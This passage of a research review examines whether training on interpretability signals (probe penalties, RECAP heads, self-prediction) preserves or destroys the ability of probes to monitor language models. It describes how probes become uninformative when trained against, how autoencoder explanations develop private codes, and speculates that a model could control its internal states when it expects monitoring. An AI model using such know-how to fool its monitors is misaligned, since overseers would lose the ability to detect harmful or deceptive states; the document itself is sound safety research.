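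The closest evidence on activations comes from Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*. They trained a model to state its confidence p in an answer, with a reward of 2p − p² if the answer was correct and −p² if it was wrong. The expected reward is highest when p is the true chance of being right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.383 to 0.049. They then compared activations before and after training using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. CKA stayed close to 1 at every layer. When they instead trained the model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable, activations in the later layers diverged from those before training.

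A CKA near 1 suggests that training erased little, but it is weak evidence about drift because CKA ignores rotations. In the two-number example, CKA would be exactly 1 after the 90-degree rotation that reduced the old probe to chance accuracy. Guo, Gu and colleagues also measured CKA only at the tokens where the model reports its confidence or writes the marker, and a safety probe may read activations at other tokens.

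A direct test would need a control for the effects of fine-tuning in general. Researchers could train one copy of a model on true descriptions of its states and another on the same questions with the answers shuffled, then run old and new probes on both. Judging by Duan's results with LoRA adapters, the old probes might lose about 0.04 in AUROC even if learning to describe its own states had no special effect on them.

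## Experiments that train the activations a probe reads

Most of the training in those studies changed activations only as a side effect. A loss can also act on activations directly, as it does in self-prediction when gradients flow into the target. In a few experiments, researchers trained a model with such a loss and then fitted new probes to it. None of these experiments is exactly self-prediction, but one comes close.

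### Pulling activations towards their own reconstruction

For *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto trained small transformers from scratch on 120,000 invented stories. Each story fills a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, so Dingeto knew which facts the model had read at any point. Probes on a middle layer could recover some of these facts.

Dingeto then tried adding a loss that moves each activation towards its own reconstruction, meaning the version of it that a reader can rebuild from what it manages to recover. At every strength tested, facts that probes had been able to read disappeared. Fresh probes lost accuracy too, so refitting would not have helped. Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, stayed the same, so a developer who watched only the model's performance would have noticed nothing. (Dingeto gives no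 accuracy figures for this experiment, which makes the size of the loss hard to judge.)

For example, if an activation is two numbers, (x, y), and the reader recovers only x, the reconstruction is (x, 0) and the loss is y². With a step size of 0.1, each update shrinks y by a fifth, leaving about 1% of it after 20 updates. A probe could in principle still read y, but any unrelated variation in the activation would now obscure it. The language-modelling loss counteracts this shrinkage only if later layers use y.

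When a model learns to predict its own activations and gradients flow through the target, training exerts the same kind of pull on the activations, but the pull can stop once the prediction is exact. With a reader that always loses some detail, the pull continues because the error never reaches zero.

The story models also showed that this differs from drift. Probes fitted to one of these models fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps, on all three random seeds, but a map like Duan's, fitted to about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations, restored their full accuracy. Such a map also worked between models that started from different seeds. Duan's old probes lost much less accuracy during LoRA fine-tuning, perhaps because a small model changes faster early in its training than a finished model does during fine-tuning.

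### Training on labels from outside the model

Dingeto's alternative is RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. It adds small linear classifiers, called heads, and trains them together with the model:

L = L_LM + w·L_head(h, y)

The model is trained on the ordinary language-modelling loss, L_LM, plus w times the loss of heads that read the activation h and predict y, a fact about the text such as whether the word "river" occurred in the last 64 tokens. The gradient flows through the heads into the model, so training pushes the model to keep that fact readable from h. Since y depends only on the text, the model can't lower the loss by changing the target.

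Dingeto tested this on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, by continuing its training on 500 million tokens. The table gives the AUROC of fresh probes for the chosen words and the increase in language-modelling loss, in nats.

| Words chosen | Head loss | w | AUROC of fresh probes | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.77–0.80 | – |
| 8 | Plain | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.047 |
| 64 | Plain | 1.0 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.064 |
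| 64 | Balanced | 0.1 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 |
| 512 | Balanced | 1.0 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 |

An increase in loss of 0.010 nats raises perplexity by about 1%. Over three seeds, the 95% interval for this increase in loss runs from −0.015 to 0.034 nats, so the true increase may be zero. With 512 words, perplexity rises much more, by 15–22%. The activation has only 768 numbers, and the model also needs them for its main task.

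The plain head loss failed with 512 words. The heads' loss fell during training, but newly trained probes could read nothing new from the activations. Each word is absent from most passages, so the heads could get a low loss by always predicting "absent". The balanced loss gives more weight to the rare "present" cases, so this no longer works. A similar failure could occur in self-description training if most labels are the same, and only a separate probe would reveal it.

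For words that Dingeto had not chosen, probes did no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one. When a probe had to tell true claims from false ones about the words ranked just below the chosen 64, it scored 0.66 on the RECAP model and 0.70 on the ordinary one. Developers therefore have to decide in advance what to monitor, which is easy for a list of words but harder for a kind of misbehaviour nobody has seen yet.

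The benefit also fades once the extra supervision stops. Dingeto removed the heads, continued ordinary training, and fitted new probes at intervals. After 250 steps, the probes' AUROC had fallen from 0.98–0.99 to 0.83–0.85. After 2,000 steps it was 0.79–0.81, barely above the ordinary model's 0.77–0.79. Because the probes were new each time, realigning an old one could not have recovered the loss. Applying the head loss at every tenth step kept AUROC at 0.85–0.90. These runs used one seed each, but they suggest that developers would have to continue the extra supervision through every later round of fine-tuning.

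A fact that a probe can read may also have little effect on the model's behaviour. When Dingeto replaced the activation at the supervised layer, behaviour changed by only about 0.003. The heads may have made the model keep a copy of the information that its later layers don't use. A probe on that copy would accurately show what the model has stored but could miss the information it uses to act.

The result shows that training can make chosen content easier to probe, but it is weak evidence about how large the trade-off would be in a large model. Pythia-160M has about a fiftieth of the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, and most of the runs on it used a single seed. Whether a word has appeared recently is also a much simpler property than whether a model intends to deceive.

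### Checking written explanations against a probe

RECAP's main purpose was to make written explanations easier to verify. Dingeto trained natural language autoencoders on the story models and found that the explanations were often false even when the activations could be reconstructed well from them. For a story about Mia, a forest and a compass, one explanation put Mia at the market with a mirror but still scored 0.94 out of 1 for reconstruction. Changing "market" to another place lowered the score by 0.10, so the reconstructor was relying on the false word.

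Dingeto calls such wording a private code. The two halves of the autoencoder train together, so a false word can come to signal something in the activation. This happened in all five runs on ordinary story models. A separately trained reconstructor didn't share the code, and using it in place of the original reduced the share of coded claims that affected reconstruction from 53–89% to 8–23%. No codes appeared in the five runs on RECAP models, whose explanations stated the chosen facts almost perfectly.

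Private codes may be less of a problem in larger autoencoders. Dingeto audited a public autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B and found that paraphrasing its explanations preserved 89% of the reconstruction score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar result when they paraphrased and translated explanations. But in Dingeto's audit, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims affected the reconstruction, which seems to depend mostly on the general topic. The true share is probably higher, because the same method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

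Probes can help separate true claims from false ones in the explanations. In a test on the ordinary story model, Dingeto flagged a claim whenever a confident probe disagreed with it. All 27 flagged claims were false, but the explanations contained 733 false claims about facts the activation could have held. Most of those facts were encoded too weakly for a probe to read confidently. On Pythia-160M, a probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965 after RECAP and 0.823 without it.

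The explanations on Pythia improved less than the probes. About 44% of the words that an explanation named were in the text, up from 6%. At the same rate of recovering words, a probe would have been correct about 80% of the time. Using larger readers and directly rewarding true statements didn't close the gap. A probe was therefore more reliable than a description in words for a question that developers can specify in advance, even though both read the same activations.

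### Training a model to lower a probe's score

RECAP trains a property to be readable, whichever value it has. Researchers can also penalise one of the values, such as "harmful". A team from Zurich and Tübingen did this in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. At each step the model writes responses, a probe scores every token, and an update to a LoRA adapter lowers the loss

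L = mean over tokens of max(0, 1 + z(h)) + β·KL(p₀ ‖ p)

where z(h) = w·h + b is the probe's score and a positive score means that the probe detects the unwanted property. A token with a score of 2 has a loss of 3, and any score of −1 or below has a loss of zero, so training stops pushing once a token is clearly on the desired side. The second term penalises changes to the model's answers on harmless requests, with β setting its strength.

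The team compared a frozen probe with one that continued training on the model's current activations after every update. For harmfulness, they used Mistral 7B, which has little safety training, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B and counted how often its answers under pressure were consistent with its answers to plain questions.

| Model and measure | Before training | Frozen probe | Updated probe | Fresh probe's AUROC before | Fresh probe's AUROC after (updated probe) |
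|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-14B, honesty | 0.47 | – | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Training a model against a fixed monitor can make the monitor uninformative. The frozen probe's loss fell to zero while the models still complied with many harmful requests. Training against the updated probe changed behaviour much more. Using a set of 16 nonlinear probes worked better still. It reduced harmfulness to 0.01 on Mistral and 0.05 on Llama, and raised honesty to 0.70. General ability stayed close to its original level.

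The safer behaviour was not always what a developer would want. At most 1% of responses to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. The models often reinterpreted the request, such as by answering a question about bombs with a recipe for a "bomb dish". Many of the other responses were broken text, especially from Mistral. The loss specifies which internal states to avoid but not what a good answer looks like. The honesty training didn't have this problem, and Qwen's answers remained coherent.

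The gains were also fragile. After the team fine-tuned one of the Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, its harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The standard Llama 3 8B, with its ordinary safety training, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. RECAP's benefits also faded after a small amount of later training, and in both cases nothing was maintaining the original change.

### How much the fresh probes prove

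Despite the large rotations during training, fresh probes worked nearly as well as the original ones had. Across the four kinds of data the team tested, including some not used in training, AUROC fell by at most 0.06.

However, the main test used labelled responses from an existing dataset, and another used responses by the original model, so the trained model only read these texts. The results show that it still represents harmful text differently from harmless text, which it has to do to understand either. They are weaker evidence about whether a probe would catch harmful responses that the trained model writes itself, which are the ones the training acted on. In one example, a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in a harmless dessert recipe, so it may partly be detecting the topic.

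Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, come closer to that test, because they fitted new probes to activations from the trained model's own responses. They trained Gemma-3-1B to prefer less toxic responses. Either a probe or an ordinary text classifier chose which response to prefer, and no gradient passed through either. The toxicity rate started at 23%:

| What chose the preferred response | Toxicity rate after training | New probes' AUROC |
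|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Average of ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

Toxicity was therefore easier to detect after training with probes than after training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model learning to prefer low-scoring responses has to preserve the features that distinguish them. Training with the classifier may instead have removed more of the obvious toxicity and left borderline cases that are harder for any probe to detect. The experiment used one seed and the results were noisy, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

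They also tried adding a probe's output directly to the loss during fine-tuning on toxic comments. The toxicity rate was 35%, compared with 38% without the probe. New probes reached 0.957–0.973, about the same as the 0.958 after fine-tuning without a probe. Because adding the probe's output barely changed behaviour, this is a weak test of whether strong pressure would damage probes.

### Should developers train on interpretability signals?

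Many AI safety researchers object to such training on principle. Zvi Mowshowitz gave the best-known version of the argument in a 2025 post, *The Most Forbidden Technique*, quoted by Byrnes (2026) in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Mowshowitz says developers should train a model only on its output. If they also train on what an inspection technique shows about how the model produced that output, the model learns to defeat the technique, and "you will rapidly lose your ability to know what is going on".

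The argument depends on T being hard to replace. If a probe is developers' only way of noticing deception, and training teaches the model to score well on it, they have nothing left to check the model against. The Zurich and Tübingen team answer that the probe can be replaced, because fresh probes still worked in their experiments. They also found that updating the probe during training changed the model's behaviour as well as its scores. They consider these results evidence against a categorical ban, though they leave open what stronger optimisation would do. Their frozen-probe results support Mowshowitz's warning about the tool used in training, but not the stronger claim that no other tool can then read the model.

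Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, made a broader case for studying such methods in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026). Some goals, such as having a model do the right thing for the right reason, may be easier to specify with internal states than with outputs. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but rule out training on internal states. Experiments would then have to determine how much damage the training does.

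Nanda was more worried about regularly refitted probes than about frozen ones, because developers can probably fit another probe after training against a frozen one. Refitting the probe throughout training puts more pressure on "the property of being probeable", and Nanda expects that this would eventually break that property. The results from Zurich and Tübingen go against this so far, because fresh probes worked about equally well after both kinds of training. But the harmfulness runs lasted only 50 updates. In one variant, the team fitted a new probe after every update, and harmfulness became harder to read in some later layers, which is weak evidence for Nanda's prediction.

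A commenter on Nanda's post defended the ban on different grounds. Developers who train on behaviour can still check a model's written reasoning and its internal states, but if they train on the internal states too, they have no earlier stage left to check. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, and that activation oracles or probes for other concepts might survive when one probe fails. Both have a point. A separate tool helps only if somebody has shown that it survives, and researchers have so far mostly tested linear probes.

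The commenter also worried that AI companies would adopt any useful method unless somebody had already proved it harmful. The dispute is partly about real plans. *Intentional design*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes using interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data.

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models but defends one kind of exception. People feel good when they believe that a friend is happy, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs. Byrnes argues that this reward changes what people want without directly rewriting what they believe. A model designed with the same separation would have no direct gradient on the states that the interpretability tool reads. Byrnes later added that indirect pressure remains, because a reward can reinforce behaviour that happens to avoid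 the signal. The separation is also hard to achieve in a language model, where the same weights usually determine both what the model wants and what it believes.

### Does the objection apply to self-prediction?

Taken literally, Mowshowitz's rule forbids any loss that compares a model's report with its activations, but the reasoning behind it applies less well to self-prediction. A probe penalty rewards one reading, such as "not harmful", whereas self-prediction rewards any state that the model predicts correctly, so it pushes states to be predictable. This is an inference from the form of the two losses, and no experiment has compared them.

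A monitor can still influence training by supplying the labels. Xi and colleagues, for example, trained a model to state a probe's estimate of the model's confidence. No gradient passed through the probe, so this is safer than a probe penalty by Byrnes's standard. But training can still change the activations the probe reads, because they and the stated confidence depend on shared weights.

### How self-prediction might help a monitor

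Self-prediction may make activations simpler and therefore easier to read. Premakumar and colleagues measured lower complexity in small classifiers but didn't fit probes to them, so it remains an inference that a simpler network would encode a monitored property more cleanly. Dingeto's reconstruction experiment gives empirical reason to doubt this, because a model can also become simpler by losing the property.

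There is more reason to expect that training a model to describe its states in words will help, because it resembles RECAP. In both, the label comes from outside the model and the gradient reaches the layers that hold the information. Dingeto found that this kind of training can make chosen content more decodable. Extending that result to descriptions in words is an inference, and it might not hold. RECAP's heads are linear and read one layer, so the information has to be linearly readable there. A language model can use all its later layers to work out an answer, so no single activation needs to be as easy to read.

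The most practical argument is that developers could check a model's reports against probes. Dingeto measured the value of such checks on explanations by a separate reader, so applying the result to a model that reports on itself is an inference. In that case, the report and the probe would depend on the same activations, and a change that makes one inaccurate could make the other inaccurate too. A probe fitted to labels from the text or behaviour would be a better check than one fitted to the model's own reports, because it would not inherit their errors.

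### How it might make monitoring harder

Training a model to predict its own activations might make it discard information that is hard to predict. Dingeto measured this loss in small models trained on stories, and other researchers have measured collapse in image models. A large language model might lose a safety-relevant property in the same way, but this is an inference. The loss is most plausible when gradients flow into the target, the predictor can't match the target exactly, and the property contributes little to the main task. In that case perplexity would not reveal the loss, just as it did not in Dingeto's experiment.

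Shifts in the directions a probe reads are a more certain problem but a less serious one, because developers can usually refit or realign the probe. Nobody has measured whether training a model to predict its own activations moves them more than other training of the same length.

A more speculative worry is that a model with good knowledge of its own states could learn to control them, and then use that control when it expects monitoring. Each step is an inference, and the closest measurements are mixed. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models learned to detect planted vectors but became worse at resisting them, so detecting a state didn't bring control over it. Anthropic's reflection training changed how active ethics-related directions were when nobody asked the model to reflect, but this was an effect of training rather than the model choosing to change its states.

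Self-prediction could also become riskier when combined with ordinary training on human preferences. Suppose a probe measures the strength of a harmful intention as a, the model reports it as p, and both start at 1. If human raters prefer reassuring reports, preference training may push p down to 0.2. A self-prediction loss of (p − a)², with gradients through the target and a step size of 0.1, then pulls a towards p. If preference training holds p at 0.2, a falls to 0.84 after one step and 0.71 after two, eventually approaching 0.2. The report and the probe would then agree, but the model's behaviour might not have changed.

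This combination is also an inference, and it depends on whether the self-prediction loss sends gradients through a. With a stop-gradient on a, that loss would push the report back up towards 1, against the raters' preference. Preference training could still change the activation through shared weights, so agreement between a report and a probe can't replace a test of the model's behaviour.
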